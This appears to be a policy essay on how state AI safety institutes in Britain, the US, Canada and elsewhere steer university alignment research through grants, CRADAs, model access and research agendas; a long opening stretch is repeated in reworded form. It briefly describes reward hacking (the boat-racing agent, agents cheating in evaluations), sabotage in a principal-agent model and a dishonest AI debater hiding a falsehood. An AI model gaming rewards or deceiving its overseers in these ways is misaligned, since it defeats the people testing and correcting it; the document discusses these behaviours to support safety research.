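# How State AI Safety Institutes Can Steer Academic Research Through Funding and Partnership

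## What state AI safety institutes are and what they can offer universities

A state AI safety institute is a government body that studies advanced AI systems and tests them for risks, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and several other governments followed within two years. Most of these institutes test models (usually with the developer's consent), advise ministers and publish testing methods, but cannot forbid anything. Some also fund or organize university research. This lets them steer academic work, meaning that they use money, access, people or a published agenda to change which questions researchers take up.

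### Origins and new names

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the science ministry. Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* describes it as the world's first such institute with public backing. It reports having over 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models. Peter Kyle, then the minister responsible, renamed it on 14 February 2025. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle added that the institute's work "won't change", but critics doubted this. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) treated a new partnership with the defense ministry's laboratory as a sign that the government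 was turning towards military and security uses of AI.

Kyle's assurance has held up, at least on alignment. Ten days after the renaming, a minister told Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute (UK AISI) still lists alignment among the solutions it works on.

The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. NIST (2023) announced it together with a consortium of outside organizations that would help develop ways to test AI. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or US CAISI. He made it industry's main point of contact in government and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons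 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

By early November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the likely reason, an executive order of 29 September that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in federal use. The second renaming seems to have changed little else. The tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match those of 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Neither version mentions alignment or funding universities.

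It is unclear how much the US body still publishes. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, reported on 8 November that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had been asking since August why its reports on particular AI systems no longer appeared. Sixteen days later the center released draft guidance for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The center therefore still publishes methods, but the draft does not explain why its reports on particular systems stopped appearing.

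### Alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. This is hard partly because training rewards something measurable, and a system can score well on that measure without doing what was intended. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, describes a simple case. OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game, rewarding it for the points the game gives for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, catching fire and ramming other boats. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players. Today's AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer, can similarly pass a test in a way its designers did not intend. NIST has a research post on agents that cheat in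 evaluations.

### Five means of steering

Money is the most obvious thing these institutes can offer universities. UK AISI makes its own grants, including through the Alignment Project, an open fund for alignment research. Canada's government gave CIFAR, a research charity, C$27 million for a research programme (Brooks, 2024, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*). In the United States, the institute's parent agency, NIST, has sometimes provided the money instead, as when it awarded Carnegie Mellon University $6 million for a joint center on testing AI.

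Computing power and access to models can matter as much as cash, because few academics can afford to train a large model and fewer still can examine one before its release. The institutes are better placed. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported US agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before release. But these agreements are between a company and a government, so an institute with access to a model may not be able to share that access with academics.

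Staff time is the third means. A government researcher can write a paper with a university group, supervise a student or explain which results would be useful to people who test models for a living. This uses no grant money, but it takes time from staff who are hard to hire.

An institute can also publish an agenda, a list of the problems it wants solved. This costs little and may influence researchers who never apply for a grant. The institute can draw on other people's work to write it. According to Brooks, the Canadian programme took its first priorities from the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, an international review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

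Institutes can also bring researchers, companies and officials together to work on shared problems. The largest example is the US consortium, which had more than 280 member organizations when NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026 and invited more to join. Its six task groups cover subjects such as measurement methods, documentation, and chemical and biological security, but none is about alignment. FedScoop found it unclear what the consortium had been doing since its launch. Unlike a grant-maker, NIST originally expected members to contribute resources, including expertise, models, data, infrastructure and even meeting space.

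### Who owns the results and who can stop the work

Each of these arrangements needs a legal form once people, money or property move between the parties. The United States has four main forms, and other countries have close equivalents of at least the grant and the contract.

A grant supports a public purpose rather than buying a product for the government's own use. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a US university can keep title to inventions it makes with federal money, while the government receives a free licence to use them. Authors normally keep the copyright in their papers. The funder can end a grant if the university breaks its terms. US rules also allow agencies to include a term that lets them end a grant that no longer fits their priorities, which is a risk for a three-year project on an unfashionable question.

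Under a procurement contract, the government buys a product such as a dataset or a set of tests. Bayh-Dole still protects the university's claim to its inventions, but the government commonly takes broad rights over the data and reports it has paid for. The government can usually cancel the contract for its own convenience, after settling the costs so far.

A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside body share work. The laboratory can supply staff, equipment and facilities, but *Title 15* of the U.S. Code bars it from giving the partner money. The partner may pay the laboratory. A partner keeps title to inventions that its own employees make alone, and the government normally gets a licence to use them. If a government employee helped make the invention, the partner can choose an exclusive licence for an agreed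 field of use. The laboratory may withhold commercially sensitive results from the public for up to five years. The agency's head can reserve 30 days to reject or amend an agreement before it takes effect, but the statute sets no rule for ending one already under way, so the parties have to settle that themselves. Another NIST consortium agreement provides for the return of members' materials on "expiration or termination" and leaves those materials the members' property throughout.

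Signing a CRADA can bring duties that have little to do with inventions. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* allows members to describe the consortium publicly only by using one set paragraph, and asks them to submit opinion pieces for clearance. These rules are an odd fit for a university, although they concern statements about the consortium and are not a general veto over members' research papers.

An "other transaction" is an agreement that certain US agencies can make outside the ordinary rules for grants and contracts. Bayh-Dole does not automatically apply, so the parties negotiate who owns the resulting intellectual property. They also negotiate the right to end the agreement. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612* has one section for intellectual property and another for disputes and termination. This flexibility is useful when a company, a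 university and an agency want unusual terms, but it also favors the party with better lawyers.

A grant is the natural choice for open-ended alignment work, since nobody can specify the product in advance. A CRADA provides access but no funding, so it suits a group that needs access and can already pay its staff and students.

### How nine bodies reach academics

| Body | Start and home | Main route to academics | Arrangement as of |
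|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | November 2023, science ministry | Its own grants | 2026 |
| US CAISSI (formerly US CAISI) | November 2023, NIST | A consortium under CRADAs | 2026 |
| Canadian CAISI | November 2024, industry ministry | A partner body, CIFAR | 2026 |
| Singapore | 2024, Nanyang Technological University | The host university | 2024 |
| Japan | February 2024, Information-technology Promotion Agency | No grants of its own; contact through national research institutes | 2024 |
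| South Korea | November 2024, Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | A consortium of companies, universities and institutes | 2024 |
| India | Announced January 2025, IndiaAI Mission | A network of partner universities | 2025 |
| Australia | Announced November 2025, industry ministry | No scheme of its own at the announcement | 2025 |
| EU AI Office | 2024, European Commission | Procurement contracts and an expert panel; separate EU programmes fund universities | 2025 |

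The arrangements dated 2024 and 2025 are from the founding period, and some may have changed since. Unlike the others, the EU AI Office is a regulator, with powers over the companies whose models it studies.

Canada's design splits the work in two. The National Research Council, a government laboratory, runs a programme on the government's own priorities, such as cybersecurity, while CIFAR steers the academic programme. This puts some distance between ministers and the choice of projects, but it does not remove interested parties. The council that guides CIFAR's programme includes representatives of Canada's three national AI institutes, and Brooks names the same three as the programme's particular collaborators. The people who know the field best are often those who stand to receive the money, so a partner body faces the same difficulty as a ministry.

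### The case for public money

AI companies are rich and have good reason to want systems that behave, but there is still a standard economic argument for government funding of this research. In *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), Richard Nelson observed that basic research often benefits people other than the firm that pays for it. A profit-seeking firm counts only its own share of the benefit, so it spends too little. Kenneth Arrow reached a similar conclusion in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He added that information is hard to sell because buyers cannot judge its value without seeing it, and once they have seen it they have no need to pay.

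A study that costs $10 million and would save each of six AI companies $3 million is worth doing, because together they would gain $18 million, but any company that paid for it alone would lose $7 million. More generally, a firm stops spending on research when another dollar would bring it less than a dollar of benefit, even if that dollar would bring society as a whole more than a dollar. The gap between the firm's benefit and society's is wider for safety research, because an accident would also harm people who are not customers of any AI company.

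The argument holds only if the knowledge spreads, the firm that produces it cannot charge the others for it, and the companies do not share the cost among themselves, as firms in other industries sometimes do. Most important for alignment, the private return must also be small compared with the cost. For some alignment work it clearly is not, because methods that make a chatbot follow instructions also help it sell. Even where all these conditions hold, they show only that firms do too little. A particular institute may still choose projects that a company would have paid for anyway instead of the missing ones.

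A serious objection to funding university research is that AI companies already do their own. The leading developers employ alignment researchers, own the computers and can study models that no university has seen. A grant to a professor with an older, smaller model might pay for a weaker version of work already under way. I think this objection holds against many possible grants, namely those for engineering on current products.

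## What state AI safety institutes are and what they can offer universities

A state AI safety institute is a government body that studies advanced AI systems and tests them for risks, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and several other governments followed within about two years. Most cannot forbid anything. They advise ministers, publish testing methods and test models, usually with the developer's consent. Some also fund or organize university research, which lets them use money, access, people or a published agenda to steer which questions academics take up.

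### Origins and new names

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the science ministry and reports having over 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models. Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* describes it as the world's first publicly backed AI safety institute. Peter Kyle, then the minister responsible, gave it its present name on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release on the change, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, named weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". Critics doubted this, and the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) treated a new partnership with the defense ministry's laboratory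 as a sign that the government was turning toward military and security uses of AI.

Kyle's assurance has held up, at least on alignment. Ten days after the renaming, a minister told Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute (UK AISI) still counts alignment among the solutions it works on.

The US institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. NIST (2023) announced it together with a consortium of outside organizations to help develop ways of testing AI. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). The department made it industry's main point of contact in government and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those involving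 cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

By early November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The likely reason is an executive order of 29 September that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in federal use (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The second renaming seems to have changed little else, since the tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match those of 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Neither version mentions alignment or funding for universities.

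It is somewhat unclear how much the US center still publishes. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported on 8 November that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on particular AI systems no longer appeared. Sixteen days after the story, the center released NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) as draft guidance for public comment. So the center still publishes methods, but the draft does not answer Congress's question about reports on particular systems.

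### Alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. This is hard partly because training rewards something measurable, and a system can score well on that measure without doing what was intended. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, gives a simple example. OpenAI had trained a program to play a boat-racing video game, rewarding it for points, which the game awards for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where targets kept reappearing and drove round it in circles, catching fire and ramming other boats. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players. Today's AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer, do something similar when they pass a test in a way its designers did not intend. NIST has a research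 post on cheating in evaluations of such agents.

### Five means of steering

Funding is the most obvious thing these institutes can offer universities. UK AISI makes its own grants, including through the Alignment Project, an open fund for alignment research. Canada's government gave CIFAR, a research charity, C$27 million for a research programme (Brooks, 2024, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*). In the United States, the institute's parent agency, NIST, has sometimes provided funding when the institute did not. It awarded Carnegie Mellon University $6 million for a joint center on testing AI.

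Computing power and access to models can matter as much as funding, because few academics can afford to train a large model and even fewer can examine one before its release. The institutes are better placed to get early access. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported US agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before release. But such agreements are between a company and a government, so an institute that can examine a model may not be able to give academics access to it.

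Institutes can also offer staff time, which is easy to overlook. A government researcher can write a paper with a university group, supervise a student, or explain which results would be useful to people whose job is testing models. This requires no grant money, but it takes up the time of people who are hard to hire.

An institute can also publish an agenda, a list of the problems it wants solved. This costs little and may influence researchers who never apply for a grant. The institute does not have to write the agenda alone. According to Brooks, the Canadian programme took its first priorities from the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

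Institutes also convene researchers, companies and officials to work on shared problems. The largest example is the US consortium, which had grown to about 280 organizations when NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026 and invited more to join. Its six task groups cover subjects such as measurement methods, documentation, and chemical and biological security, but none is about alignment. FedScoop found it unclear what the consortium had been doing since its launch. A grant gives universities resources, but NIST originally expected consortium members to contribute their own, including expertise, models, data, infrastructure and meeting space.

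### Who owns the results and who can stop the work

Each of these arrangements needs a legal form once people, money or property move between the parties. Four forms are relevant in the United States, and other countries have close equivalents of at least two of them, the grant and the contract.

A grant supports a public purpose rather than buying a product for the government's own use. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a US university can keep title to inventions it makes with federal money, while the government gets a free license to use them. Authors normally keep the copyright in their papers. The funder can end a grant if the university breaks its terms, and US rules also allow agencies to include a term that lets them end a grant that no longer fits their priorities. That term is a particular risk for a three-year project on an unfashionable question.

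Under a procurement contract, the government buys something it wants, such as a dataset or a set of tests. Bayh-Dole still protects the university's claim to its inventions, but the government commonly takes broad rights over the data and reports it has paid for. The government can usually cancel the contract for its own convenience, after paying the costs incurred so far.

A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is a contract by which a federal laboratory and an outside partner share work. The laboratory can supply staff, equipment and facilities, but *Title 15* of the U.S. Code does not allow it to give the partner money. The partner may pay the laboratory. The partner keeps title to inventions that its own employees make alone, and the government normally gets a license to use them. If a government employee helped make the invention, the partner can choose an exclusive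 license for an agreed field of use. The laboratory may also keep commercially sensitive results from the public for up to five years. The agency's head can reserve 30 days to reject or amend an agreement that a government-run laboratory proposes, but the statute sets no rule for ending an existing one, so the parties have to settle that themselves. Another of NIST's consortium agreements provides for the return of members' materials on expiration or termination, and the materials remain the members' property throughout.

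Signing a CRADA can bring duties that have little to do with inventions. According to its *AI Consortium FAQs*, NIST lets members describe the consortium in public only in one set paragraph and asks them to submit opinion pieces for clearance. These rules are an odd fit for a university, even though the set paragraph applies to statements about the consortium and the page contains no general veto over members' research papers.

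An "other transaction" is an agreement that certain US agencies can make outside the ordinary rules for grants and contracts. The Bayh-Dole Act does not automatically apply, so the parties negotiate who owns any inventions. They also negotiate the right to end the agreement. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612* has one section on intellectual property and another on disputes and termination. This flexibility is useful when a company, a university and an agency want unusual terms, but it also favors the party with better lawyers.

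A grant is the natural choice for open-ended alignment work, since nobody can specify the product in advance. A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) suits a group that already has salaries but lacks access, and doesn't help a group that cannot pay its students.

### How nine bodies reach academics

| Body | Start and home | Main route to academics | Arrangement as of |
|---|---|---|---|
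| UK AISI | November 2023, science ministry | Its own grants | 2026 |
| US CAISSI (formerly US CAISI) | November 2023, NIST | A consortium under CRADAs | 2026 |
| Canadian CAISI | November 2024, industry ministry | A partner body, CIFAR | 2026 |
| Singapore | 2024, Nanyang Technological University | The host university | 2024 |
| Japan | February 2024, Information-technology Promotion Agency | No grants of its own; contact through national research institutes | 2024 |
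| South Korea | November 2024, Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | A consortium of companies, universities and institutes | 2024 |
| India | Announced January 2025, IndiaAI Mission | A network of partner universities | 2025 |
| Australia | Announced November 2025, industry ministry | No scheme of its own at the announcement | 2025 |
| EU AI Office | 2024, European Commission | Procurement contracts and an expert panel; separate EU programmes fund universities | 2025 |

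The arrangements dated 2024 and 2025 are from the founding period, and some may have changed since. The EU AI Office is the only regulator among these bodies, with powers over the companies whose models it studies.

Canada splits the work between two bodies. The National Research Council, a government laboratory, runs a programme on the government's own priorities, such as cybersecurity, while CIFAR steers the academic programme. This puts some distance between ministers and the choice of projects, but it does not remove interested parties. The council that guides CIFAR's programme includes representatives of Canada's three national AI institutes, which Brooks also names as the programme's particular collaborators. Handing the choice to a partner body does not solve this problem, because the people who know a field best are often those who stand to receive the money.

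### The case for public money

The standard economic argument for government funding of AI safety research is that companies will spend too little on it, even if they are rich and have good reasons to want systems that behave. Richard Nelson, in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), observed that basic research often benefits people other than the firm that pays for it. A profit-seeking firm counts only its own share of the benefit, so it spends too little. Kenneth Arrow reached a similar conclusion in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) and added that information is hard to sell, because buyers cannot judge its value without seeing it and have no need to pay once they have seen it.

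If a safety study costs $10 million and would save each of six AI companies $3 million, it is worth doing because the companies would save $18 million in total. But any company that paid for it alone would lose $7 million. More generally, a firm stops spending when another dollar would bring it less than a dollar of benefit, even if that dollar would bring society as a whole more than a dollar. Safety spending also protects people who aren't customers of any AI company but could be harmed by an accident, which widens the gap between the benefit to the firm and the benefit to society.

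The argument depends on premises that may not hold. The knowledge must spread to other firms, and the firm that produces it must be unable to charge them for it. The companies must also fail to share the cost among themselves, as firms in other industries sometimes do. Most important for alignment, the private return must be smaller than the cost, and for some alignment work it clearly is not, because methods that make a chatbot follow instructions also make it easier to sell. Even if all the premises hold, they show only that firms do too little of this research. A particular institute may still spend its money on projects that a company would have paid for anyway.

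This is why the companies' own research is a serious objection. The leading developers employ alignment researchers, own the computers and can study models that no university has seen. A grant to a professor with an older, smaller model might fund a weaker version of work the companies are already doing. The objection probably succeeds against grants for engineering on current products.

That argument is weaker where a company has little to gain, or something to lose, from the answer. A university group can spend years on a theory with no foreseeable product, or show that a safety method several companies rely on does not work. It also trains people whom companies and institutes later hire, and it can independently check a developer's claims about itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI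 rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select. The British and US institutes also test models, so "entirely" is an overstatement, but their tests depend largely on the companies' cooperation, as does much of what an academic could do without an institute's help.

### Capture and public-interest research

An institute that funds independent research can also compromise its independence. Capture occurs when a funder's or partner's interests determine what researchers study, find or say, to the public's detriment. The term comes from economists' work on regulatory agencies that end up serving the industries they oversee. Both companies and ministries can capture a research programme. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the US center was recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics worry that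 officials there could mute or alter findings to please the technology industry, which would combine government and corporate capture. Others think the closeness might bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

Every funder who names a topic influences what people study, which is the point of steering. That influence is capture only if it also harms the public, for example through a dropped question or a withheld result.

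Public-interest research produces results that are open to outsiders and whose value does not depend on one sponsor's profit or mission. A secret test that prevents a cyberattack may be excellent government work, but it does not qualify because nobody outside can check it or build on it. An openly published technique that improves only one company's product does not qualify either, because its value depends on that company's profit. A method for detecting deception by AI models qualifies if it is published in enough detail for a rival laboratory to try it on its own systems, whether a ministry or a company paid for it.

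## Writing a research agenda that academics will take up

An institute sets its research agenda before it makes any other decision about universities, because the agenda largely determines who applies and who is competent to judge the applications. A call for proposals can name the problem (a specified topic) or let applicants propose one (an open topic), and most agendas fall somewhere between. A call as vague as "Make AI safe" gives a mathematician nothing to work on. A very detailed call avoids this, but if the official who wrote it misunderstood the problem, her work will be based on the same mistake.

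### What UK AISI publishes

*Our Research Agenda*, published in 2025, is the broadest of UK AISI's lists. It covers six areas of risk, from cyberattacks to AI's influence on human opinion, and three kinds of solution: safeguards against misuse, control of systems that may be untrustworthy, and alignment. UK AISI presents it as a snapshot of current priorities and withholds some methods and objectives that it considers too sensitive to publish. The published version gives no detail on "dual-use science", the institute's term for AI that could help with dangerous as well as useful scientific work. A university biologist therefore cannot tell from it whether government staff have already answered a given question.

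Problem books are narrower. UK AISI's *Academic Engagement* says they come out of workshops and set out the research questions that participants agree are important. The first, on AI and security, came from workshops at DEF CON 32, a 2024 hacker convention. Its themes include weaknesses in the software that AI systems run on and malicious use of open and closed models. The institute then drew on the book for its list of priority areas for collaboration, and UK AISI's *Grants* refers applicants to its "Problem Books and Research Statements" to see what the institute would like to fund. Workshops help funders find out what specialists already agree on, but they are probably a poor way to find ideas that only one participant supports.

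UK AISI's Alignment Project has the most detailed list, *Our priority research areas*, which sorts questions by academic discipline and advises readers to skip to their own. For example, it has questions about incentives for economists and about human judgment for cognitive scientists. A typical entry explains the problem and why it matters, then lists subproblems and suggested reading. The project's call for proposals also welcomed people who were only beginning to explore the subject.

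### From a worry to a theorem

The institute's alignment team finds many of these questions by sketching safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. The team drafts one for a proposed alignment method, looks for steps that lack good evidence, and tries to restate each gap as a problem in an existing field. Pfau (2025) explained in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that this approach is appealing because it splits a broad claim into pieces that different people can work on at the same time.

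One problem in UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* starts from the non-technical worry that a future AI system may be able to do things its makers never anticipated, so a safety measure designed around known behavior may fail.

Economists have a standard model of a similar problem, in which an employer hires a worker, cannot watch the work, and can pay only according to the result. If the developer is the employer and the AI system is the worker, the reward in training corresponds to pay. In this model, "unanticipated abilities" are exactly the actions the worker can take that the employer does not know about.

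The economist Gabriel Carroll solved a version of this problem in 2015. He proved that a linear contract, which pays the worker a fixed share of output, gives the employer the best guarantee whatever the unknown actions turn out to be.

Suppose the employer knows of one action, which produces output worth 100 and costs the worker 9 in effort. With a 30% share, the worker can earn 30 − 9 = 21 by taking it. The worker will prefer an unknown action only if it leaves them at least 21 after effort, and since pay is 30% of output, that action must produce at least 70 on average. The employer keeps 70% of the output and so is guaranteed at least 49 on average. In general, for a share *α*, known output *y* and effort cost *c*, the guarantee is (1 − *α*)(*y* − *c*/*α*). With these numbers, it is largest at a share of 30%.

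The proof assumes that output never falls below zero. That is reasonable for a salesman who at worst sells nothing, but not for a worker who can sabotage the firm. Suppose an unknown action takes no effort and has an even chance of producing 200 or destroying 1,000. Pay cannot be negative, so the worker gets 60 half the time and nothing otherwise. The worker then averages 30, more than the 21 from honest work, while the employer loses an average of 430.

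UK AISI points to this assumption. It asks which mechanism is best when such harmful actions exist, given that making harm less likely may also make the model less useful. An economist who has never trained a neural network can start work on this question, and other economists can check the proof. The theorem will help with real systems only to the extent that training makes an AI respond to reward roughly as a worker responds to pay. Contract theory cannot establish whether it does, so somebody else has to test it.

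### How specific is too specific

The questions for complexity theorists, who study how much computation a problem requires, are narrower still. Many concern debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue and a human judges which gave the more truthful and useful information. The method is meant to make honesty the winning strategy, even on questions the judge could not answer alone.

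A dishonest debater can sometimes win by splitting a false claim into many parts, only one of which is wrong, in a way that prevents either side from finding it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the example of a debater who falsely claims that an enormous number is prime. The debater can split this into separate claims that each of *q* ranges contains no factor. The opponent may know from a quick test that the number is not prime but have no practical way to find the range that contains a factor. Picking a range at random exposes the falsehood with a probability of only about 1/*q*.

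In the paper's remedy, the opponent estimates how likely each part is to be true instead of finding the false one. The first debater must then challenge one of those estimates, which is hard for a debater who does not know where the falsehood is. But the proof that a suitable estimator exists relies on an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, UK AISI suggests that this is probably unavoidable and asks researchers to prove it or find a counterexample.

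Few questions about AI safety are that clear, but the clarity comes with dependence on one approach. Nine of the ten subproblems in that first group refer to prover-estimator debate, on which the institute's alignment team has based its own sketch of a safety case. If the protocol turns out not to work, there will be little reason to solve much of the list. The questions for learning theorists, by contrast, are too open-ended. One is to find a concise theory that predicts what large training runs will produce, which would be very useful but gives a newcomer little idea where to begin.

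UK AISI acknowledged on the forum LessWrong that the more detailed sections of its research agenda reflect what its own teams and collaborators had worked on, rather than what matters most. It also said it had deliberately chosen areas that the AI safety community underrates. Both are predictable when staff write the agenda, because they know where the safety argument has gaps and have favorite ways of filling them. Professors would have favorites too, and might be paid to pursue them. A sensible division of labor is for staff to identify the gaps and for outside academics to describe them in the language of their field. A single gifted official can do both jobs, as the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider did for American computing in the 1960s, but an institute cannot plan on finding one.

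The Alignment Project also accepts proposals on topics outside its list, and it points applicants to lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control. This is an easy way to find topics missing from its own list.

Deciding how often to revise an agenda is harder, because AI changes within months while a doctorate takes years. One answer is to revise some parts more often than others. A list of the tricks that currently defeat a model's safeguards needs constant updating, whereas the question about Carroll's assumption will be just as good in five years. Funding should also last about as long as the question it supports. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the fund has closed to applications and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A theorist who spent a year learning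 about debate could therefore find the problems still posted but the fund closed.

### What it costs to move a scientist

The best evidence on whether researchers follow an agenda comes from *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), which studied the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Many NIH grants go to ideas scientists propose themselves, but the agency also issues targeted calls, each of which sets aside roughly $2–3 million for a fairly narrow subject such as brain tumors in children.

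Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, used an algorithm to score how closely each funding call matched a scientist's earlier papers, then looked at who applied. Scientists who pass up a well-funded call because it is too far from their own work show that the money on offer was not enough to make them move. From many such decisions, adjusted for how many rivals each applicant expected, Myers could estimate how much extra money would make up for a given change of direction.

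Getting scientists to change direction takes a lot of money. Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, estimated that a 30% change in a scientist's work costs roughly $4 million, more than the NIH pays under any of its common types of grant. An earlier version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), found that a shift of one standard deviation requires four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. That shift is smaller than it sounds. An appendix to Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Her average next project would be something like a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. A project one standard deviation further away would be a method for tracking mutations in that virus.

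Similarity to past work mattered far more than money in scientists' decisions to apply for funding. Being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

Myers also tested whether winning a targeted grant changed scientists' research by comparing applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

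These figures apply only loosely to alignment research. A biomedical scientist who changes direction may have to replace equipment that often costs over $100,000 per item, while a theorist needs little more than time to read. Students also have less to give up than established researchers. The figures could be biased in either direction, because NIH staff often use targeted calls to fill gaps that scientists have avoided, but Congress may push staff toward subjects that scientists already find promising. The results do not show that steering wastes money, since Myers found that targeted calls may attract more productive scientists, which could more than make up for the extra cost.

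Even so, the study is a strong argument for writing agendas by discipline. The Alignment Project's first grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If Myers's estimate is even roughly right for theorists, grants of this size will seldom persuade a complexity theorist to become a machine-learning engineer, but they might well persuade her to work on a different problem in complexity theory.

### Letting applicants choose the topic

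The US Air Force traditionally specified what it wanted from its small-business research programme, for example a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it tested the alternative by adding open competitions in which a firm could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need.

*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared firms just above the funding cutoff with firms just below it, separately for the two kinds of competition. Evaluators score the proposals independently, and the budget determines how far down the ranking funding extends. Firms close to the cutoff should therefore be similar apart from the award. The main sample contained 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award of this kind.

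| Later outcome | Approximate sample average | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a specified award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the small-business programme | 17% | +11.4 percentage points | No positive effect |
| Venture capital investment | 7% | +12 points | No positive effect |
| Patent | 11% | +8.9 points | No positive effect |
| Further small-business research awards | – | No effect | More likely |

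The specified awards did worse even though they were three times as large in the first phase (about $150,000, compared with $50,000). They led only to more awards of the same kind, which suggests that some firms were making a living from the programme without ever supplying the military with a product.

Open competitions drew younger firms, more of them from places like Silicon Valley, so the difference might reflect better applicants. Howell and colleagues tested this in several ways, and Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* reports that the gap remained among 507 firms that had applied to both kinds. Among the specified topics, those specified more loosely also did better on patents.

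The Air Force study does not justify an alignment fund simply issuing a call with no set topics. The typical success in the study is a firm that already has a technology for civilian customers and discovers that the military might buy it too. Investors learn from the award that a very large customer is interested. A university group has no product to adapt, and no customer for a proof about debate. The Air Force programme also pays for applied work, and the outcomes in the table would not capture an excellent alignment paper.

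Openness helped the Air Force because firms knew about technologies it had never heard of, and that reason carries over to alignment, where mathematicians know techniques that no one at a safety institute has considered. But the firms also had a fair idea of what a customer might want, whereas a mathematician new to alignment usually cannot tell which gaps matter. This favors specifying the questions in the agenda, letting researchers choose the methods, and reserving some money for open topics. The Air Force has aimed to put 80% of this budget into open competitions. No comparable experiment shows what the share should be for alignment.

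### Should governments steer science at all?

In the 1930s, British scientists argued about whether research should be planned. J. D. Bernal, a crystallographer and a Marxist, made the case for planning in *The Social Function of Science* (1939). He thought unplanned science was wasteful because researchers duplicated one another's work and industry took what was profitable, while urgent human needs went unmet. He wanted society to organize research around those needs, with plans flexible enough to change as results came in.

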